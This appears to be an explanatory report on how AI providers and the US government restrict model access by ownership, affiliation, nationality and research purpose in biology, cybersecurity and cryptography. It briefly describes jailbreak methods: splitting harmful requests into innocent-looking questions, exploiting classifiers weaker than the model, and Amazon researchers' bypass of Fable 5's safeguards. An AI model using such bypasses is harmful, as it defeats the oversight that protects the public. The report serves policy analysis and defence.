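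OpenAI still can't see who uses a reseller's account, but it can now hold a known company responsible for those users and cut the company off if it ignores abuse. The approval requirement seems to cover services that offer the model itself, so a firm that builds a tax adviser or a game on the model would presumably not need approval. Shadow APIs, which sell access without disclosing the route, are unlikely to seek approval. But the requirement makes it easier for OpenAI to justify closing their accounts, since it only has to show that they sold access without approval, not who their customers were.

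### How to count indirect and combined ownership

A 50% threshold is easy to apply when one company owns another directly, but it becomes ambiguous when ownership passes through several layers of companies or is split among several owners.

Suppose a manufacturer in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin that wants to use Claude. One can calculate the manufacturer's share of the Dublin firm by multiplying:

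0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36%

Multiplying the shares along the chain gives the manufacturer less than 50% of the Dublin firm, so a rule based on that figure admits the firm. A control test instead checks whether each company in the chain controls the next. The manufacturer can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote the other shareholders in the Dublin firm. The control test therefore treats the Dublin firm as controlled by the manufacturer and excludes it.

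Multiplied shares measure how much of the Dublin firm's profits the manufacturer is entitled to, while the link-by-link test identifies who makes the firm's decisions. Anthropic argues that a foreign state could pressure whoever is in charge, so the link-by-link test suits Anthropic's purpose better. The phrase "directly or indirectly" does not specify which method to use, but the broader ban on control from an unsupported region would cover the Dublin firm under either method.

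Multiplying isn't always the more lenient method. Suppose the manufacturer owns 30% of the Dublin firm directly, and also 45% of a holding company that owns the remaining 70%:

0.30 + (0.45 × 0.70) = 0.615, or 61.5%

If another party controls the holding company, a link-by-link test counts only the manufacturer's direct 30% stake, and the firm is allowed in. Multiplying the stakes along the ownership chain and adding the direct 30% gives the manufacturer a clear majority, so the firm is excluded.

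Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30% of the Dublin firm and an Irish founder owns the other 40%. The firm passes if the provider considers each stake separately, because neither Chinese company has a majority, but it fails if the provider adds the stakes together, which lawyers call aggregation, because the Chinese total is 60%. Anthropic's 2025 text refers to entities more than 50% owned by "companies" in unsupported regions, and the natural reading of the plural is that stakes are added together.

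It is debatable whether the two Chinese investors' stakes should be added together. Investors who have never met won't necessarily vote together, and the Irish founder may well run the firm in practice. But the Chinese government could put pressure on both investors. That argument fails if one investor is Chinese and the other Ethiopian, yet their stakes appear to count together under Anthropic's wording.

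### Two US government rules that resemble Anthropic's

The US Commerce Department published its own ownership rule, the Affiliates Rule, on 30 September 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic announced its version. The department lists foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive certain American goods, software and technology. The rule extends the same licence requirements to any unlisted company in which listed entities directly or indirectly own 50% or more.

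The rule adds together the stakes held by different listed entities. It applies to indirect ownership one link at a time, following the US Treasury's approach to sanctions. If a listed company owns half of a second company, and that company owns half of a third, the third is covered, even though the listed company's effective stake in it is only 25%. A significant minority stake doesn't trigger the rule by itself, but it is a warning sign that an exporter has to investigate.

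The rule has been suspended for most of its existence. The US government suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension, which was due to end on 9 November 2026, until 10 January 2027. The bureau has yet to consider the public comments on the original rule. The rule may never return, but a company that wants to comply if it does must be ready to trace its customers' owners at short notice.

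Anthropic's rule is much broader in one respect, because it excludes companies based on the country their owners are in, while the Affiliates Rule applies only to companies whose owners are on a list. Anthropic also refuses the companies its rule covers, whereas those covered by the Affiliates Rule can apply for a licence.

The second government rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts remote access to computing power based on whether a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by renting chips in third countries. Unusually, it attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security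 Council.

This rule controls chips and data centres, not the use of finished models. Chips require a licence only when a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to such customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than it takes to answer a user's question to Claude.

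Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among several data centres that function as one. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also abolished the export classification for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which in this respect moved the government further from controlling models themselves.

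The location of a customer's headquarters can also help it qualify for an exemption. The rule introduced new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying customers whose ultimate parent is in the United States.

The countries the US government restricts also differ from those Anthropic restricts. Iraq and Lebanon are on Anthropic's list of supported places, although both have long been under a US arms embargo. A company in Baghdad can use Claude, but a data centre may need a licence for its chips before it can rent the company a large amount of computing power.

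The table compares how the three rules would treat a Dublin software firm depending on who owns it. The entries for the Affiliates Rule are for a case where the rule is in force and the Chinese owners are on one of the lists.

| Who owns the Dublin firm | Anthropic's rule | Affiliates Rule | Remote computing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the firm | Excluded, because the Chinese company has control | Covered | Covered, because the ultimate parent is in China |
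| Two unrelated Chinese companies own 30% each | Probably excluded, because the stakes seem to add up | Covered, at 60% in total | Probably not covered, because neither is a parent |
| A Chinese and an Irish company own exactly 50% each | Excluded only if the Chinese side has control | Covered, because 50% is enough | Depends on which company counts as the parent |
| A Chinese company owns 40% and appoints most of the board | Excluded, because the Chinese company has control | Not covered, but a warning sign | Depends on whether it counts as the parent |

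### What affiliation tests mean for a researcher

These rules were written with companies in mind and fit universities badly. A university usually has no shareholders, so the 50% threshold does not apply. The remaining tests are where it is registered, where it has its headquarters and who controls it. Tsinghua University in Beijing fails all three. Xiamen University's campus in Malaysia is in a supported country, but the parent university in China controls it, so it should fail as well.

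Researchers also have looser ties to institutions than most employees do. Suppose a Tsinghua professor spends a sabbatical year at Oxford while Tsinghua continues to pay her. By Meduza's account of the rule, she may not use Claude, even on Oxford's licence, because she still works for an organisation registered in China. If she resigns and Oxford hires her, she may immediately use it for the same research. The rule as Meduza reports it also makes no exception for people with a second employer, such as a chemist who works for both the University of Hong Kong and the University of Toronto.

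Other ties don't count. A doctoral student at Oxford on a Chinese government scholarship is normally not an employee of any Chinese organisation, so she passes. A grant from a Chinese company to an Oxford laboratory doesn't give the company any ownership of the university. Ignoring these ties is rather arbitrary if the worry is pressure from a foreign state, because a student whose scholarship requires her to return home may be easier to pressure than a professor with a permanent post.

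Co-authors don't affect eligibility either. A researcher in Toronto can write a paper with a colleague in Beijing, but she breaks Anthropic's policy if she lets him use her account. The policy restricts access to Claude, so it does not obviously stop her from sending him Claude's answers.

The Commerce Department's lists include several Chinese universities, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Anthropic's rule excludes every university in China, whether listed or not. A listing could matter more to a provider without an ownership test if a listed university owned half of a start-up in Germany, the Affiliates Rule came back into force, and the law treated access to a model as an export.

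Providers are known to check only a few of these things for ordinary access. Anthropic asks for an organisation's registration details, and OpenAI may look the organisation up in official records. Neither is publicly known to check for joint appointments, visiting posts, foreign grants or co-authors, though providers can ask more about an institution when they vet sensitive research.

In practice, the host university has to do the checking, because its contract requires its users to follow the regional policy. Anthropic's *K12 Terms* impose the same duty on schools, which must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information. A university's personnel office may know that a visitor is on leave from Tsinghua, but the IT department that issues Claude accounts probably doesn't. The visitor gets an Oxford email address, so to Anthropic she looks like any other member of staff.

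A provider could look for such ties in published papers, which list the authors' institutions. The results would be unreliable, since papers often appear a year or more after the work and many authors keep listing an institution they have left. Common names would cause further mistakes because a search for "Wei Zhang" would find thousands of papers by different people.

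## Vetting the purpose of research in biology, cybersecurity and cryptography

A provider usually has no reason to care what a user's work is for, except in a few fields where the same answer can help to cure a disease or to spread one. For example, a vaccine designer choosing a target needs to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Someone who wants to alter a virus so that it evades the immune system needs the same information, and could ask a model for it in exactly the same words.

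*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this question to show why a filter that reads only the text will make mistakes however strict it is. Refusing denies help to the vaccine designer, but answering lets an attacker split a plainly harmful request into ordinary-looking questions and get an answer to each. The model can look for signs of the user's motives in the conversation, but the user may have lied. Wybitul concludes that providers need facts about the user that are hard to fake, such as an ID, an institutional affiliation or an official certificate.

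### Matching topics to credentials

In Wybitul's design, experts first divide a field into categories by topic and risk. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, requires knowing how to obtain it, cultivate it, purify it and operate the equipment. The experts rate each kind of knowledge by how often people use it for harmless and harmful purposes. The provider then decides which credential users need to access each category. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and information on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate.

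As the model writes an answer, the system classifies the answer and looks up whether the user holds the credential for that category. If the category is clear and the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and explains which check the user would need to pass to get the answer. In borderline cases, it can let the model answer but keep fuller logs, or hold the answer for a safety review.

Sorting is the hard part, and Wybitul considers three ways to do it. A provider could train a separate model for each level of clearance. This is very secure because each model lacks the knowledge its users aren't cleared for, but the provider might have to maintain dozens of models. It could instead confine each sensitive topic to its own module inside one model, so that an attacker who kept the module from switching on would also lose the knowledge, though nobody has shown that this works. Finally,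 it could use classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what the model writes. Providers already have these, but they are often less capable than the model they check, and attackers can exploit the difference.

How verification affects users depends on what the provider does today. If it already refuses a question, offering verification can only help, because people who don't want to be verified are no worse off. If it now answers the question freely, requiring verification will leave some legitimate users worse off. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every pathogen-related question would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that an ID check costs less than $2 per user. The 0.85% average is a little misleading, though, because a virologist would face the check constantly and most other people never would.

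Under the approach that Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, the company tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, and adds protections only if it could. One protection is vetted access, which the company can tighten for a user who keeps setting off its safety monitors. A red team then tries to get past all the protections together, with advantages such as full knowledge of how they work. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

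The two proposals complement each other fairly well. Wybitul explains in more detail what a credential should give access to, while Shah and colleagues would require the developer to show that the whole arrangement withstands an attack. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes are cruder than Wybitul's design, because they mostly admit a person or organisation to a tier and then relax the filters for a whole field.

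### What OpenAI asks of biologists

Organisations that want to use OpenAI's general-purpose models for biology fill in the *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form. The applicant must give a verifiable identity and affiliation, and show authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. Postdoctoral researchers usually can't sign contracts for a university, so someone more senior has to be involved. The research purpose must be "consistent with the applicant's institutional mission". OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval and at any time afterwards.

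Approval covers only the work described in the application. Acceptable uses are broad and include vaccine development, genomics, public health, biosafety, regulatory work and supervised teaching. If the information in the application changes, the organisation must tell OpenAI, and failing to do so is a serious breach of contract. For example, a laboratory approved to study crop genetics would have to report a move to human viruses.

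The security questions are mainly about the organisation's own staff. Applicants tick boxes to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, a named person who oversees use of the programme, and controls against insiders who abuse their access, which might include regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary. Customers must also cover what OpenAI owes third parties if somebody uses their credentials in breach of the terms, except for government bodies that cannot legally agree to this.

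These answers are largely self-reported. They still have some value because they give OpenAI a person to call and grounds to end the contract. An organisation with no reporting channel would also have to lie in writing to claim it had one.

OpenAI has a second route for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with it. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, they apply through their account representative, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks and continues to monitor for abuse. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. It does not state on either page how many institutions it has admitted.

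### GPT-Rosalind and the biodefence programme

OpenAI keeps its most capable biology models in a separate family, GPT-Rosalind, which helps with tasks such as analysing genomes, designing experiments and working out why a laboratory procedure failed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first version in April for qualified enterprise customers in the United States, and named Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the early users. On 11 September, OpenAI opened the models to eligible organisations worldwide.

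OpenAI judges applicants on whether their research has a clear public benefit, how well they govern it, and how tightly they control access. *Request access*, OpenAI's form for the preview stage, required applicants to limit access to individuals with a defined and approved need, and to withdraw it promptly when the need ended. After submitting the form, applicants showed a government ID and gave basic business information.

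OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two current tiers of access, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology, and some of the organisations in it can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation in Discovery needs a further review to move up. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, so the users it has examined most closely get both stronger models and lighter supervision. This is a reasonable reward for passing a harder review, but it also makes a mistake in that review more harmful.

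OpenAI has separate rules for university laboratories. At a US university without an OpenAI enterprise agreement, a laboratory's principal investigator (the scientist in charge) or a designated lead can apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which doesn't include the API. If the university does have an agreement, the laboratory goes through the university's administrators instead. Approval for one laboratory doesn't extend to others at the same university, even though they share an email domain. A laboratory outside the United States depends on an institutional application. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* says OpenAI will provide a managed workspace for qualified organisations that have no enterprise account.

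Every approved organisation must use the models only for internal work. It can't build them into a product for customers or let an outside collaborator log in.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a further programme, which offers free API access to people who build defences against pandemics and biological attacks. It is open to qualified applicants anywhere, including academics, non-profit organisations and companies. Separately, OpenAI gives access to selected US government bodies and allied partners with approved public health or biodefence missions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using its access to study treatments and vaccines for new threats. OpenAI has also given access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder.

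The application for OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* is more like a grant proposal than a security check. Applicants explain who will do what, when and where, how they will share the results, and what they could achieve with different amounts of funding. They also answer questions about biosecurity, access controls and the team's readiness. Making up a detailed project is harder than falsely ticking a box, provided that the reviewer knows enough biology to notice problems. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive but gives no detailed feedback on those it rejects, so a genuine applicant may never learn why they were turned down.

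### OpenAI's tiers for security work

In cybersecurity, OpenAI also admits individuals. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Those were planned figures, and OpenAI's current help pages include no member count. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the highest tier at the time unlocked GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks.

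The programme is now part of OpenAI's Daybreak product. OpenAI says everyone can use the models under standard safeguards to review code, fix flaws and think through possible threats. Users with Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals on some models when they analyse malware, respond to a break-in or check whether a reported flaw is real. Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing and vulnerability research, and is limited to approved businesses, with a few individual exceptions. Organisations with Red access can use the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber model, but to use GPT-6 Cyber they need further approval and must list the internet addresses they will connect from.

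The strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that an earlier Astra model had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that the company would at first limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and register a hardware security key, a small physical device used to sign in. OpenAI required existing members to meet the account-security rules by 1 October 2026 or lose access. The key makes it much harder for a thief to take over a trusted account, but it does not show what the rightful owner is doing. Organisations follow a different process and may have to describe their security skills, the defensive work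 they plan and the workspace they will use. OpenAI also considers whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which probably favours people who already have a reputation.

Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI's troubleshooting page doesn't list the excluded regions. As with OpenAI's other identity checks, support staff can't overturn a failed result. OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue after it found a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would be readmitted.

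Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't offer their access to customers. The models still refuse requests that look offensive, abusive or too ambiguous.

### From Project Glasswing to Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic began with a much smaller group in April 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early use of Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Axios reported that there were about 40 organisations, and that Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* lists Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Amazon Web Services among the partners. JPMorganChase was the only major bank included, but four others reportedly got to test the model after US officials urged it.

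As far as is publicly known, Glasswing had no set of criteria that an outsider could meet to qualify. Anthropic chose organisations whose software much of the world depends on, which is a sensible way to fix many flaws quickly. This left out small firms and independent researchers who find such flaws for a living. The government later helped decide who got access too, clearing Mythos 5 in June for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, as DW reported.

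Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, in place since October 2026, that adjust the cyber safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The table compares them with OpenAI's two tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Individuals: ID, paid plan and hardware key. Organisations: verification and an account of their defensive work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes |
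| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Review of the organisation, its skills and its plans | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | ID or business verification, and a description of the security work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
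| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, and a review carried out with the US government | Attacks on systems such as power grids, to test them |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. Red Team applicants need stronger evidence, preferably from sources Anthropic can check itself. A penetration testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems at their request, needs a recent credit in the CVE system (the public catalogue of software flaws) or a recognised testing accreditation, either one in its own name. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, describe its services publicly and employ two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a contract, test report or client reference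 from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough.

In-house teams have to show that their organisation has a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Red Team applicants also have to attest that their staff undergo background checks and work on devices the organisation controls.

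No tier permits mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference or physical damage. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can check for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Approval in this programme does not change the biology filters. For most of 2026, Anthropic had no comparable public route for biologists. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted places for academic and non-profit laboratories, but biologists and chemists who took one could use only the Opus models. The stronger Fable models blocked professional biology and drug development. Anthropic rewrote its biology filter that month, but Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus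 catastrophe’*.

At the time, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government. Researchers can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the way to access that model's advanced biology capabilities. The company refers there to those with access as "a set of vetted organizations", without giving a number.

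### How a purpose check becomes an affiliation check

Providers can only infer an applicant's intentions from what the applicant writes, their organisation, their past work, and what they do once they have access.

OpenAI's rule is that a research purpose should fit the institution's mission, so the same purpose can lead to different results depending on the applicant's affiliation. For example, three applicants might submit the same paragraph about designing antibodies against Lassa virus. The first works at a vaccine institute, whose mission fits the purpose. The second works at an accounting software company, and OpenAI would want to know why the company needs antibodies. The third is a retired virologist who works alone. She may be the best scientist of the three, but she has no institution for OpenAI to compare her purpose with, and the programme admits only organisations.

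It makes sense for AI providers to let a researcher's employer do part of the checking. A vaccine institute, for example, usually knows what its scientists are working on and what is in its freezers. It can also review risky experiments in advance and dismiss staff. A provider on the other side of the world can do none of this.

But an institution vouches for its staff in general and doesn't read each question they send to a model. A dangerous insider by definition has the right affiliation, and OpenAI's requirements on access reviews and background checks suggest that it knows this. Wybitul's biosafety certificate has the same weakness. It shows that an authority trusts the holder to handle pathogens, and the provider has to infer from this that a particular question is innocent.

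Security work is easier to check than biology research because someone else can confirm part of its purpose. If a tester wants to break into a bank's network, the bank can say in writing whether it agreed. Influenza has no owner who could give a virologist the same kind of permission. The closest equivalent would be a grant award or a biosafety committee's approval for a particular project, which a provider could ask to see.

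Track records are also more useful in security. A CVE credit shows that someone, whether employed or independent, found a real flaw that entered a public catalogue. This helps explain why both companies can let individuals into their lower cyber tiers. Neither company relies on track records for its top tier, however. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red even with 50 CVE credits, but a firm with one recent credit may qualify for Red Team Access.

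Of these checks, only monitoring covers what people do with the model. It can reveal that a laboratory approved for crop genetics has started asking about human lungs. It works less well on single questions. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that one biology request can look legitimate even when the user is hiding its purpose. The provider therefore has to look for patterns across weeks of use, and by then the user already has the early answers.

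Purpose checks depend heavily on affiliation, so the rules on countries and owners matter here too. Anthropic's usage policy applies in full to everyone in its cyber programme. A German security firm with a majority owner in Shanghai would therefore be rejected because of its ownership, however good its evidence that its work is defensive. The vaccine designer at the Chinese-owned company in Munich would also be rejected if Anthropic runs its biology programme the same way.

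### Cryptography as a new restricted subject

Until late 2026, these programmes gave cryptography much less attention than malware or viruses. Cryptographers design the mathematical methods that keep messages, payments and passwords private, and they test those methods by publicly trying to break them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how its researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

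The companies handled their next discoveries differently. On 30 November, Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. Two days later, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the US National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. These disclosures concerned separate weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today.

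In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at each company had found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods. They were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards, or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

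The new safeguards create the same difficulty as the question about viral proteins. An academic who looks for a weakness in a cipher so that others can replace it does the same mathematics as a spy who wants to read the messages. Checking for permission doesn't help tell them apart, because a public standard has no owner who could authorise an attack on it, and the field makes progress through such attacks. In their statement, the two companies defend their own research by saying that a system earns trust through repeated attempts to break it, which is an equally good argument for letting outside cryptographers use the models.

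Outsiders are also needed to check the results. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that anyone can confirm a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. A modest speed-up like the one on AES is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but often only a human expert can tell whether the proof is about the right claim.

In their statement, the companies don't offer academic cryptographers any route to fuller access, and none of their published programmes clearly provides one:

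- Anthropic's cyber programme accepts universities and, in its lowest tier, individual researchers. The work it lists is malware analysis, penetration testing and the like, with no mention of finding mathematical weaknesses in ciphers. The proofs for Red Team Access, such as testing certificates and client references, are ones that few mathematicians have.
- OpenAI's Daybreak has similar aims, and its higher tier is for businesses.
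- OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* is open to faculty and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics and computer science, among other fields. They must work at an eligible institution in a supported country and have published relevant research in the past three years. This is a route to ordinary ChatGPT access, and the eligibility rules don't promise fewer refusals.

A cryptographer could still apply to one of the cyber programmes and explain the work, and a reviewer might approve the application. Track record would be a good test for these applicants, since academic cryptographers publish their attacks under their own names and colleagues can quickly judge whether the work is sound. For now, a professor who wants to know whether the undisclosed weakness also affects a related cipher can't see the finding and has no assured way to use a model that could help rediscover it.

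## The June 2026 order against foreign nationals and US export law

In April 2026, Anthropic decided for itself which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. In June, the US government used export law to override the company's choices about its next two models. Export law regulates what Americans may send abroad or reveal to foreigners. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers people who only type questions into a model and read the answers.

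### From the executive order to the shutdown

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to help decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

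The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. But it doesn't take away the powers agencies already had, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

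At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, in any country. This included foreign employees at its American offices. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

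Allied governments lost access too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that many already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling", because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China.

### Two accounts of the trigger

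Anthropic says the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. The researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify flaws in software. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's side as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. He considered the bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon work.

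In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the flaws were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no frontier company could release anything. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

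Anthropic ran those tests itself and badly wanted its models back, but others can easily check what a cheap public model can do. The government's public explanation was much less detailed. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested both its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a shutdown, unless the centre reached that view only afterwards.

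Some people suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Its twelve questions included whether other models had the same capability and whether his department had tested them all to the same standard.

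### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which made exceptions for Mythos 5 only. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes its main terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give access to the organisations listed in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The government had in effect replaced a nationality check with an affiliation check for Mythos 5, so a French engineer at another American company could use the model again only if the annex listed her employer.

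Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes some sense, because the government knew who would use it, whereas Fable 5 was for the general public.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to stop the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases and passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, but it also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

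Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them
- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

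Fortune (2026) interpreted the early access as a way to settle security concerns before a release and avoid another delay. Neither the new classifier nor any of the four commitments concerns nationality. The government had demanded a citizenship check but restored worldwide access without one, which suggests that its real concern was the safeguards. Anthropic's privacy policy still reflects the original demand. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed the policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

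### Exports, deemed exports and foreign persons

The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means, roughly, the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) covers sending such an item out of the United States "in any manner", and also releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. For instance, if an engineer in Ohio shows controlled turbine designs to an Indian colleague at the next desk, she has exported them to India.

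For individuals, "foreign person" means anyone who isn't a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Anthropic described the June order as covering "foreign nationals", but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter used the regulations' definition, so green card holders should have been free to use the models if Anthropic had been able to identify them.

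If a person has ties to several foreign countries, the citizenship or permanent residence they obtained last normally determines which country the export goes to, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. If the person's status is uncertain, an employer can ask the bureau, which will look at their family, professional, financial and employment ties. The State Department's separate rules for weapons are stricter. Under these rules, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residence counts.

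| Person working in the United States | Country under Commerce rules | Countries under weapons rules |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen who also has a French passport | None, not a foreign person | None |
| Iranian citizen with a green card | None, not a foreign person | None |
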